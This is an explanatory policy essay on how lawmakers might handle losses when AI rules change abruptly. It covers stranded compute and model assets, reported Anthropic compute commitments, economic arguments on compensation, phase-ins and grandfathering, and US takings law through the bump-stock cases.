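# Compensation, grandfathering and stranded assets when AI rules change abruptly

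## What an AI rule can devalue and how lawmakers can handle the loss

A legal transition is the change from an old rule to a new one, including the gains and losses for people who acted under the old rule. Legal transitions matter in AI policy because developers spend very large sums years before they earn them back, while legislatures are still writing the rules.

Suppose a developer has bought chips, spent months training a model on them and signed up customers for the launch. A week before the launch, the legislature bans the release of any model that capable. The developer broke no law when it spent the money, and the ban applies only to future releases, but much of what the money bought is now worth less. Lawmakers have to decide who should bear the loss.

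Applying a rule only to the future does very little to protect the owner of an existing investment. In *Transition Policy* (2003), the legal economist Louis Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. A tax change that comes after the first year and spares that year's return still affects the other twenty-nine. Kaplow also insists on counting gains along with losses. If a rule bans one developer's model, a rival whose weaker model stays legal may pick up the developer's customers without having done anything to earn them.

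How much a developer loses when an AI rule changes depends on what it owns. A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value before the end of its expected life, in this case because of a rule. A redeployable asset is hard to strand because its owner can sell it or move it to another lawful use at little loss.

### Compute, models and deployments

Compute means chips, the buildings that house them, contracts for electricity and commitments to buy more capacity later. In their 2025 accounts, the large cloud companies spread the cost of a server over roughly five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in the same year that this was too long for AI chips, given their product cycle of two or three years. Buildings and grid connections last for decades.

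Chips are fairly easy to redeploy, because the same chip can run another model or do another company's work. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, trains its Grok models in its own data centres, called Colossus. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity there to Anthropic, the US developer of the rival Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's share prospectus quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Luis Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Given this demand, an owner with spare chips that summer would probably have found a tenant quickly.

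But chip rents in 2026 reflected a shortage, which a rule can end. If a rule bans one developer's model, other developers will still bid for chips. If it stops all training above a certain scale, many chips come onto the market just as the best-paying users leave it, and the 2026 rents become a poor guide to resale value. The rest of the compute bundle is also harder to move or transfer than the chips. A building stays where it is, a power contract usually serves one site, and the holder of a purchase commitment can pass it on only if the supplier agrees.

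A trained model is much easier to strand. The developer cannot recover the training cost by selling the model, because a buyer would want to release it and the ban forbids that. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. The $9.7 billion covers all the company's research, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of any one model. If the law allows internal use, the developer can still have the model write code or help train a permitted successor. A ban destroys most of a model's remaining value, but that value would have disappeared fairly soon anyway, because models age faster than chips and a better release from a rival can draw customers away within months.

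Deployments are the customer contracts and the software that people have built on a model. The contracts are weaker legal claims than the revenue suggests. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by use, and that much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned, less than it took in during the following quarter. The customer often owns the software. A hospital that has built a records tool on one model can usually move it to another, but it has to rewrite instructions and repeat tests. In the example, nobody has built much yet because the model never launched. If the ban had come a year after launch, much of the loss would have fallen on firms that had never trained a model.

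### The sums at stake in late 2026

Anthropic's accounts illustrate how large compute commitments have become. When the company published its share prospectus in October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In an amendment of November 10, Anthropic itself gave a total of $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

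Anthropic could not simply cancel most of this. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), pointed to the company's amendment of November 2, when the total stood at $895.4 billion. Anthropic disclosed there that $213.8 billion was subject either to termination rights or to conditions not yet met, such as a supplier finding finance. The remaining $682 billion or so, about 76%, was subject to neither. The share had looked similar in September, when Reuters saw a confidential draft. About 80% of a $518 billion total was then non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to the version of the Reuters story on the Utah news site KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

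According to the newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and pay any shortfall. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. It can end its $44.9 billion contract with Microsoft early only if Microsoft breaches it, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A law against releasing a model would not meet any of these conditions, so on the reported terms Anthropic would still have to pay after a ban. The SpaceX agreements are more flexible because either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

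But a ban would cost Anthropic only part of the $900.9 billion, because the company gets computing capacity for its money. The stranded part is the gap between the contract price and what the capacity would be worth in its next best lawful use. If a contract for $10 billion of capacity lets the holder sublet it for $8 billion, the loss is $2 billion.

The loss could also spread beyond the developer. Lenders have put up roughly $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use, and the chip company Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. The big cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the scale of AI financing was making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It expected the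 hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 and pass $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Counting leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, the Bank put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). These figures measure how much money is tied up and are not forecasts of what a safety rule would destroy.

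Resale values also call for caution because circular financing, in which suppliers fund the customers who buy from them, makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge, according to the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Anthropic, for instance, arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Google, all of which supply chips or computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). If suppliers' money is supporting the demand for chips, a rule that scared off those suppliers could lower the price of compute for many more firms than it covered.

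### Four ways to handle the loss

Lawmakers can apply a rule immediately and pay nothing, or they can offer transition relief, which is anything that softens the losses. The main forms of relief are phase-in, grandfathering and compensation, and a single law can combine them.

If lawmakers apply the rule to everyone from the first day and pay no compensation, owners bear their own losses. The developer cancels its launch and writes off most of the training cost, and its customers go elsewhere. It rents out its chips or uses them for permitted work.

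A phase-in delays a rule or applies it in steps, so that owners can recover part of the cost of existing assets. With a twelve-month delay, the developer launches on schedule and sells the model for a year before withdrawing it. A model may earn most of its money in its first year, so the delay could spare the developer nearly the whole loss, though it would do little for the owner of a new building.

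Grandfathering exempts assets or activities that existed before a rule from some or all of it. Its effect depends on how the exemption is worded. A developer that has trained a model but not released it can launch it if the exemption covers all models already trained, but not if it covers only those already released. Under the wider exemption, the developer can sell the model for as long as there is demand, while a competitor that finishes training an identical model a week after the cutoff cannot sell it.

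Compensation is money paid to those who lose from a new rule, funded by the state or by a levy on an industry. If the rule bans a model, the ban applies from the first day and the developer is paid for its training cost, its lost profit or some fraction of either. Taxpayers or other AI companies bear the loss instead.

For a safety rule, the choice of relief also decides how long the danger lasts. If the legislature banned the model because it could help someone build a weapon, a phase-in leaves that risk in place for a year and grandfathering leaves it there until customers lose interest. Compensation removes the risk immediately, but somebody has to find the money and agree on the amount. (All relief also affects what firms choose to build before a rule arrives.)

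### Which losses the rule caused

To agree on an amount, lawmakers have to separate the loss caused by the rule from the loss that would have happened anyway. The natural mistake is to take what the developer spent and subtract what its assets are worth now. That charges the rule with every bad turn since the purchase, including wear, newer chips and better rivals. The proper comparison is between two values on the same date:

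loss caused by the rule = value without the rule − value with the rule

It can be hard to separate the losses a new rule causes from a company's other losses. Cape Fear Advisors' figures show Anthropic's quarterly revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and also mentioned data-retention problems with one model and claims of a seasonal dip. A company that faced a new rule during such a slowdown would be tempted to blame the rule for the whole shortfall.

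This version of the opening example uses invented numbers. The developer bought its compute a year ago for $10.0 billion, spent $2.0 billion on training, and spent $0.5 billion on winning customers and building software for them. Since then, newer chips have come out and a rival has released a better model. The model's value is what it would earn after subtracting a market rent for the chips it runs on, so that the same dollars aren't counted in the value of both the model and the chips.

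| Billions of dollars | Spent | Worth without the ban | Worth under the ban | Loss from wear and competition | Loss from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Model | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Deployments | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 12.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The developer can truthfully report that assets it bought for $12.5 billion are now worth $6.1 billion, but the ban accounts for $2.0 billion of that $6.4 billion drop. The ban removes three quarters of the model's remaining value but only about 15% of the compute's value, because someone else will rent the chips. This assumes a narrow ban. If the law stopped large training runs across the whole industry and the chips were then worth only $3.0 billion, the loss on compute would be $3.5 billion and the total loss $4.5 billion.

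The method does not always favour the government. If the model would have earned $5.0 billion, the ban costs the developer $4.7 billion on the model alone, and a refund of the $2.0 billion training cost would cover less than half of that loss. With the numbers in the table, the same refund would be more than twice what the developer lost to the ban. A law that promises to "make developers whole" therefore has to specify whether it will refund what they spent or replace the earnings they expected.

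The measured loss also depends on the date of the comparison. Kaplow observes that an investment can lose value as soon as a reform becomes more likely, before any law changes. If buyers on the eve of the vote had put the chance of the ban at 60%, they would have valued the model at 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or $0.66 billion. Its value would then fall by only $0.36 billion when the ban passed, and measuring the loss from that day would miss the other $0.54 billion. The developer will want an earlier starting date. The government can answer that the developer knew the risk when it invested, and may be able to cite the developer's own documents. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, discusses political risks including possible nationalisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

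## The economic case for and against paying for losses from new rules

Until the late 1970s, most writers on legal change thought that anyone who had invested under an old rule deserved some protection from the new one. *Legal Transitions* (Graetz, 1977) attacked that view for taxes, and *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended the attack to every kind of law. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment* (Logue, 1996) described opposition to such protection as the dominant view among legal academics, though it disputed part of that view.

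The economic argument over compensation is mostly about how expecting it may change what firms decide to build, years before a rule arrives. By the time a legislature bans a model, the developer has already spent the money, and compensation only moves the loss to somebody else.

### Why a new rule resembles other business risks

Economists don't usually want the state to compensate companies for losses when customers' tastes change or a rival invents something better. Graetz (1985), in *Retroactivity Revisited*, asked why losses from new laws should be treated differently. Legislatures often change laws, so investors can allow for a new law just as they allow for a new competitor.

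Graetz also rejected the most common argument for relief, that people relied on the old rule. Taxpayers expect protection largely because legislatures have usually given it, so the expectation can't also be the reason for giving it. But he thought very large losses could justify relief, and that phase-ins were often better than grandfathering, which delays the benefits of a reform and often rewards the most aggressive tax planners.

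Kaplow compares legal change to flooding. If the state pays for half of all flood damage, someone deciding how much to build beside a river will ignore that half, as will their insurer, and too much will be built there. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss. Without the state's payments, an owner who wants protection can buy insurance, and the insurer can charge more for a bigger building. Owners can also diversify by holding small stakes in many businesses, so that no single loss matters much. Kaplow emphasizes diversification because much regulation falls on large companies with many shareholders.

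### A worked example

Suppose an asset costs 100 to build and earns 130. It has a 40% chance of proving dangerous, and the owner has to build it before anyone can tell. Running a dangerous asset would cause harm of 150 to other people. If the owner closed it before it earned anything, they could salvage 20.

Once the danger is known, closing the asset is the right decision. Running it would produce 130 and do 150 of damage, a net loss of 20, while closing it recovers 20. Without relief, the owner expects 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 20 = 86, which is less than the 100 it costs to build, so the owner does not build.

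| Policy | Owner expects to receive | Does the owner build? | Owner's expected gain | Other people's expected loss | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 86 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compensation | 130 | Yes | 30 | 44 | −14 |
| Grandfathering | 130 | Yes | 30 | 60 | −30 |

Under full compensation, the state closes the dangerous asset and pays the owner 110, the difference between 130 and 20. Taxpayers expect to pay 0.4 × 110 = 44 so that the owner can gain 30. Under grandfathering, the asset keeps running and the people it harms expect to lose 0.4 × 150 = 60. Kaplow likewise ranks compensation above grandfathering for bans on hazardous products when both give the same amount of relief.

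Private insurance would not cause the same problem, because the owner has to pay for it. An insurer that promised to pay 110 after a ban would need a premium of at least 44. Building would then leave the owner with a certain 86, so the owner still would not build.

Relief does not always change the owner's decision. If the chance of danger were only 20%, the owner would expect a return of 108 without relief and would build, and society would expect to gain 8. Compensation would then cost taxpayers money but would not cause overbuilding. With these numbers, the owner builds without relief whenever the chance of danger is below about 27%. Even at 40%, a small payment would not cause overbuilding. The owner's expected return is 14 below the cost, so the payment after a ban would have to exceed 35 to make building worthwhile (0.4 × 35 = 14).

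But relief also weakens the owner's reason to look for danger. Suppose a test could show in advance whether the asset is dangerous. Without relief, the owner would pay up to 18 for the test, because it offers a 60% chance of safely earning a profit of 30. With full compensation or grandfathering, the owner earns the 30 either way, so it would pay nothing for the test. Kaplow makes a similar point about liability for past harm, which gives producers a reason to investigate their own products. This matters for AI because a developer can often learn about a model's dangers before any regulator does.

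The same logic applies to land. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found in *The Taking of Land* that paying nothing is efficient, and paying in full is not, when the state's decision to take land doesn't depend on how the owner has used it. Miceli and Segerson (2007) explain in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* that any lump sum, meaning a fixed amount that does not rise with what the owner builds, would work as well as zero. In the example, the state could pay 110 to every potential owner when it discovers the danger, whether or not they had built anything. Nobody would then build just to collect the money, but the state would be paying for many assets that were never built.

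Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient if owners can influence the state's decision. In the example, the state closes the asset because the harm of 150 exceeds the loss of 110 from closing it. An owner who could raise that loss to 160, perhaps by getting hospitals to depend on the asset, might keep it open. Without compensation, the owner has a strong reason to try. Kaplow doubts that this happens often, because an owner who builds more also has more to lose and most rules cover whole classes of activity. His argument is weaker for advanced AI, where a rule may cover only a few models and hospitals may already use one of them.

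### When the assumptions change

The example rests on several assumptions that favour giving no relief. Kaplow says he makes such assumptions to keep the problem manageable, not because they are always realistic.

Suppose the asset is always safe, but there is a 40% chance the government bans it by mistake. Without relief, the owner again expects 86 and doesn't build, and society misses a gain of 30. Compensation gets the asset built, but the government still closes a good asset 40% of the time, so society expects to lose 14. Kaplow gives the example of a building that stands in the way of a new highway. Demolition destroys its value whether or not the highway was a good idea. Grandfathering works much better here because the safe asset keeps running and society gets the whole 30.

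Lawmakers can't limit grandfathering to mistaken bans, since a government that knew a ban was a mistake would presumably not enact it. The case for grandfathering therefore depends on how often governments are wrong. If the correct bans stop a harm of 150, grandfathering is better than no relief only when more than half of all the bans are mistakes.

A ban aimed at a disfavoured firm also closes a safe asset, but here compensation may change what the government does. If officials want to hurt the firm, paying it 110 defeats the purpose. If they then leave the firm alone, it builds the asset and society gains 30. Graetz sets this problem aside by assuming that new laws apply fairly generally and do not deliberately impose losses on a political minority. Kaplow accepts that fear of abuse may explain why constitutions require payment for seized property, but warns that a government that must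 pay for seizures may be able to do similar damage through regulation.

The analysis changes again if nobody will insure the owner. In the version with a 20% chance of danger, building the asset is worth 8 to society, but an owner with all their savings in it might refuse to build because they would have a one in five chance of losing 80. Either compensation or compulsory insurance would get the asset built, but Kaplow sees an advantage in compulsory insurance because the premium can reflect the risk. At a 20% chance of danger the premium would be 22, and the owner would keep 108 for certain and build. At 40% the premium would be 44, and the owner would still not build.

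If the owner can't foresee the rule at all, the threat of losing money has no effect on what it builds. An owner who feels sure the asset is safe expects 130 and builds under every policy. Society then expects to lose 14 if the state closes dangerous assets, with or without compensation, and 30 if it lets them run. So a complete surprise removes the incentive argument against compensation but leaves grandfathering as costly as before. But a policy of paying for surprises does not stay secret. Kaplow points out that if a government keeps rescuing people after promising not to, they eventually stop believing the promise.

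Governments may also ignore costs they don't pay, which economists call fiscal illusion. Suppose a dangerous asset causes harm of only 50. Closing it would waste 110 to prevent that harm, but a government that looks only at the harm closes it anyway. The owner expects this and doesn't build. If the government had to pay the 110, it would leave the asset open. The owner would then build, and society would expect a gain of 130 − 0.4 × 50 − 100 = 10. A duty to pay can therefore benefit society in this case, even though the same duty causes overbuilding when the harm is 150.

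Fischel and Shapiro (1989), in *A constitutional choice model of compensation for takings*, approached this conflict by asking which rule people would choose before they knew whether they would be owners or taxpayers. People who expected the government to serve the majority at the minority's expense would choose partial compensation for owners. In the example, a partial payment of 30 is too small to make anyone build the asset with a 40% chance of danger, but large enough to stop a government that counts only its own costs from closing an existing asset to prevent a harm of 20.

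The results of these models depend heavily on who controls the government. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found that when landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires, they invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule.

Kaplow thinks the fiscal illusion argument is incomplete, because governments don't usually collect the benefits of their decisions either. A safety agency that pays 110 to close an asset and prevents 150 of harm does not receive the 150, so it may close too few assets. This is a serious worry for AI safety rules, because their main benefit may be that an accident doesn't happen. Compensation could also make a government more willing to act, since it spreads the cost over taxpayers and quietens the people who would have objected. Kaplow calls the evidence limited, but cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found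 that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that having to pay discourages road projects.

### The cost of leaving people angry

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, gave a reason to pay based on how people react to uncompensated losses. He defines three quantities. The efficiency gain is the benefit of a measure minus the losses it inflicts. Demoralisation costs are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathisers, plus the production lost because people who fear the same treatment work or invest less. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on compensation, including with everyone else who has a similar claim. They exclude the compensation itself, which only moves money from one person to another.

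On this account, the state should compensate when demoralisation costs exceed settlement costs, but drop the measure if both exceed the efficiency gain. In the worked example, closing a dangerous asset brings an efficiency gain of 150 − 110 = 40. If settlement costs are 10 and demoralisation costs are 25, the state should close the asset and pay compensation, for a net gain of 30. If demoralisation costs are 5 instead, it should close the asset and pay nothing. If settlement costs are 50 and demoralisation costs are 60, it should not close the asset.

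Michelman suggests that a new law would demoralise people more than a flood that costs them the same amount because people can get used to random losses and insure against them, whereas a majority chooses whom to burden and may choose the same people again. People who fear this will spend time and money defending themselves. He claims only that a utilitarian defence of existing compensation law has to assume people think this way, not that he has shown they do.

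He also says a claim is stronger when the loss is large, easy to measure and clearly different from what everyone else has suffered, and when it is doubtful that the measure does more good than harm. A claim is weaker if the losers had enough influence to win concessions while the measure was going through. A large AI developer might do well on the tests of loss but badly on the test of influence. Settling claims could also be expensive, because customers, cloud companies and chip suppliers might have claims that are hard to tell apart from the developer's.

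Kaplow accepts that such feelings count if people have them. He is less sure how strong they would be in a country that had never promised compensation and where private insurance had developed instead. Adler shows in *Legal Transitions* (2003) that the issue is awkward for economists, who often assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. On that assumption, retroactive rules make people worse off if they believe such rules are unfair and prefer that the state not treat anyone unfairly. Economists could avoid this conclusion by adopting an objective account of welfare, on which satisfying a preference doesn't always make a life go better, but they tend to favour the preference view.

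Adler also doubts that welfare can always settle the choice. One policy might fine some firms for things they did before a rule existed, while preventing injuries to other people because firms took more care. He says he does not know whether that outcome is better or worse overall than the alternative. If the two really can't be ranked, someone who cares only about total welfare can choose either.

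### Promises and past compliance

Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, argues that the comparison with floods wrongly treats a change in the law as if it were a change in the facts, and that the older view based on reliance better explains how legal change should work. That view favoured relief when the state repealed a rule that had invited people to act in a certain way.

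Logue argues that if the government uses a tax subsidy to encourage investment and then withdraws it, investors will demand a larger subsidy next time. He calls the extra amount a default premium. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance of losing a subsidy before they receive it. A promise of 125 is then worth as much to them as a certain 100, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. Investors may also think repeal is quite likely, because the government that made the promise also decides whether to break it. Logue therefore wants the government to guarantee grandfathering for subsidies meant to encourage investment. He admits that this reduces the government's flexibility and that nobody has measured the trade-off.

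Graetz denies that tax benefits are contracts and thinks treating them as contracts would make it too hard for governments to adapt. Governments can also avoid much of the problem by paying subsidies at the start, because an investor who already has the money doesn't need a grandfather clause. In Kaplow's example, a subsidy of $100 a year for ten years might be worth about as much as $800 paid immediately.

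The argument about promises applies to only some AI investments. A state makes something like a promise when it offers a ten-year tax break to attract a data centre, but not when it simply hasn't banned a model yet.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives a reason to exempt existing assets even if the state promised nothing. He imagines a factory that installed a legally required smoke scrubber five years before a better and cheaper one came onto the market. A new factory should install the new scrubber. The old factory would have to buy it and remove the old one, and would cut pollution only by the difference between the two, so it may be better to leave the old scrubber in place.

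The worked example has the same feature. If everyone knows that an asset will do harm, building a new one is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 30, because the asset earns 130 and costs 100. But an existing asset is worth running as long as the harm is less than 110, because closing it gives up 130 and brings in only 20. So if the harm is 80, lawmakers should forbid new assets but let existing ones continue. If the harm is 150, they should also close existing ones.

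This argument for grandfathering applies only to precautions that last, such as equipment or staff training. Shavell sees no reason to exempt anyone from new rules about things they do repeatedly, such as inspecting a tank for leaks. Monitoring how people use an AI model seems similar to inspecting a tank, so a developer could apply a new monitoring rule to an old model without wasting much earlier spending. Retraining the model to meet a new design standard could be much more expensive. Shavell also criticises the exemption that legislators gave old US power plants, because it lasted so long and let owners modify dirty plants without losing it.

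He also finds no basis for grandfathering under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose the harm is 80 and the owner has to pay for it. If the asset proves dangerous, running it still earns 50 after that payment, more than the 20 from salvage, so the owner rightly keeps it open. Before building, however, the owner expects only 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 50 = 98, so rightly does not build. With grandfathering and no liability, the owner would still rightly keep a dangerous asset open, but would have been wrong to build it.

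### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

AI developers can hardly say they never expected regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Anthropic's share prospectus, described above, warned investors about political risks. The case against compensating developers is fairly strong when a rule addresses a danger they have described in public, because they could have tested for it before spending the money.

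Developers can prepare better for regulation when they know what a rule is likely to target. If they know lawmakers worry about biological weapons, for example, they can train their models differently. If they know only that there is a 40% chance of some rule, they can build less, but they can't tell which assets to avoid. Developers who predict a rule may still expect somebody else to cover their losses, in which case they will build as if the law had promised them compensation.

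Diversification protects investors well if the state bans one company's model. Most shareholders of a large cloud company own other things, and some will own shares in the rival that picks up the customers. It protects them less well if the state stops all large training runs, because chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders could lose money at the same time. Even then, compensation would only shift the loss to taxpayers, many of whom would also be shareholders. The argument for relief is stronger for a small firm that built its only product on somebody else's model, because it may not be able to spread the risk and probably couldn't have tested the model for hidden dangers.

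Private insurance against an AI ban looks difficult. Kaplow notes that makers of hazardous products tend to know more about hidden dangers than insurers do. If the makers of the riskiest models were the most eager to buy cover, insurers would have to raise their prices, and safer developers would drop out. Developers can also influence whether the insured event happens by lobbying for or against the rule.

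The assumption that rules apply generally is also doubtful. When only a few companies train the most capable models, a rule written in general terms may in practice affect only one of them. The worry about disfavoured firms is therefore more serious for AI than for most industries, and it is probably the best argument for compensating a large developer.

It is hard to know whether AI rules will usually be right, but this matters less when the possible harm is larger. With a harm of 150, grandfathering beat no relief if more than half of the bans were mistakes. With a harm of 1,500, more than 95% of them would have to be mistakes. Society's expected loss under compensation would stay at 14, because the dangerous asset closes before it does any damage. Under grandfathering, the loss would rise from 30 to 570 if the bans were all correct. Strict liability would also stop working properly at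 that scale, because the harm could exceed what a company can pay.

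## US takings law and products banned without payment

Economists disagree about when compensation is worth paying, but in some cases the US Constitution requires it. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and the Supreme Court applies the same rule to the states. What an AI rule will cost the government therefore depends partly on which losses count as takings.

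Companies with large claims against the federal government sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist trial court, and can appeal to the Federal Circuit. Most of the recent cases about banned products come from these two courts.

### The questions a court asks

A court first asks whether the owner had any property for the government to take. The Takings Clause protects property but doesn't create it, so the owner has to show that the property right comes from another source, such as state law or a federal statute. An owner who can't do that loses at this first step, however much they invested.

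If there was property, the court asks whether the government seized it or only regulated it. A government that seizes or occupies property generally has to pay, even if the seizure is small and has a good purpose.

If the government only restricted how the owner could use the property, the court asks whether any value is left. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had bought two beachfront lots before the state banned building there, and the trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. The Supreme Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economic use of land, unless it is enforcing a limit already in property law, such as the nuisance rules that stop owners from seriously harming their neighbours. Very few rules destroy enough value to meet this test. The Court remarked in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 95% loss would not be enough.

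Courts judge most other restrictions by the three-factor test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the Court held that it owed the owner nothing. The factors are the economic impact on the owner, the interference with investment-backed expectations (what the owner could reasonably count on when investing) and the character of the government's action. Under the third factor, a general programme that spreads burdens across many people is less likely to count as a taking than an action that resembles a physical invasion. The Court gave no formula for weighing the factors, and owners usually lose. If an owner wins under *Lucas* or *Penn Central*, the regulation is a regulatory taking, meaning that it burdens property so heavily that the Constitution requires payment.

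### Bans on goods

Kansas outlawed making and selling alcoholic drinks in 1881. Peter Mugler had built a brewery there four years earlier, when brewing was legal. It was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. It reasoned that people own property on the understanding that they won't use it to injure the community, and that Mugler could still use his building for anything lawful.

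*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) involved traders in Native American artifacts that contained eagle feathers. The artifacts were older than the federal laws protecting the birds, but regulations banned their sale. The Court found no taking, and so no compensation was due, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. In effect, the government had grandfathered possession but not sale.

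*Lucas* went further on personal property, meaning property other than land and buildings. The Court wrote that governments have traditionally controlled commerce so closely that an owner of goods should know that a new rule might make them worthless.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that supported prices by requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court held that the government has to pay for goods it seizes, just as it does for land, but kept the idea from *Lucas* that owners of goods must expect regulation. It reasoned that people expect new rules about what they may sell, but don't expect officials to take their property away. It accepted that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as a seizure but not require the same payment.

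### The bump-stock cases

A bump stock is a sliding rifle stock that uses recoil to make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people using rifles fitted with these devices. The federal firearms agency, known as ATF, had advised in ten letters between 2008 and 2017 that certain bump stocks were legal. But in December 2018 it classified them as machine guns. Owners had ninety days to destroy them or hand them in, and ATF offered neither payment nor an exemption for existing devices.

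Owners sued and at first lost. In *McCutchen et al v. USA* (2019), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed their claim because the government was using its police power, the general power to protect health and safety. The Federal Circuit reached the same result for a different reason in *McCutchen v. United States* and *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, both decided on the same day in 2021. Congress had banned machine guns in 1986, before these bump stocks existed, and the owners conceded that ATF's new reading of the ban was valid, so they had never had a right to keep the devices. Even if the ban was ambiguous, they had bought the devices subject to ATF's power to interpret it. The ten letters did not help them, because ATF had warned in its public handbook that it could correct a mistaken classification.

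The Federal Circuit deliberately avoided the police-power argument. The Supreme Court has treated "public use" as extending as far as the police power, so if every use of that power were exempt from payment, it would be hard to say which takings still required compensation. Judge Evan Wallach, who agreed only with the result, would have relied on the police power, citing a long line of cases in which governments confiscated contraband and stopped dangerous uses of property without paying.

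The owners' concession stopped mattering in June 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down ATF's rule.

A year later, in *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas let Brian Lane, who had owned three bump stocks, proceed with a takings claim. The government argued that its rule only explained existing law. The court provisionally assumed that the rule had changed the law, because owning a bump stock was legal one day and a crime the next.

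The government also argued that an invalid rule can't cause a taking, because the officials had no authority to issue it. The court rejected this argument, relying on a 2024 Federal Circuit decision. Landlords in that case had sued over the federal pandemic eviction ban, which the Supreme Court had already struck down. The Federal Circuit held that officials acting within the normal scope of their duties can take property even if their action turns out to be unlawful. Two days after the Texas ruling, the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the landlords' case, *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025).

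The government withdrew its police-power argument, which the same court had already rejected. It still argued that it had never acquired ownership of Lane's bump stocks, but the court thought it was enough that he had to surrender or destroy them to avoid prosecution.

The court assumed that the facts Lane alleged were true and asked only whether they could support a claim, not whether the government owes him money. The June 2025 order appears to be the latest published ruling in his case.

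A much larger claim is at a similar stage in the Court of Federal Claims. Slide Fire, which made bump stocks and held the patents on them, alleges that it destroyed more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, which would total about $30 million to $102 million. The court ruled in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) that the company could pursue this claim and another for the cost of destroying the devices. It had explained its reasoning in a May 2025 ruling, quoted in the blog post *Allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings claim* (2025). As with the raisins in *Horne*, a formal demand backed by penalties is enough for a physical takings claim, even if no official carries the property away.

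Slide Fire can also seek payment for ten patents that it says the rule made useless. The court held that *Lucas* can apply to intangible property, a question the Federal Circuit has left open. This part of the ruling looks less secure. A patent lets its holder stop others from making a product but doesn't give the holder a right to sell it. Slide Fire could still have enforced its patents while the rule was in force.

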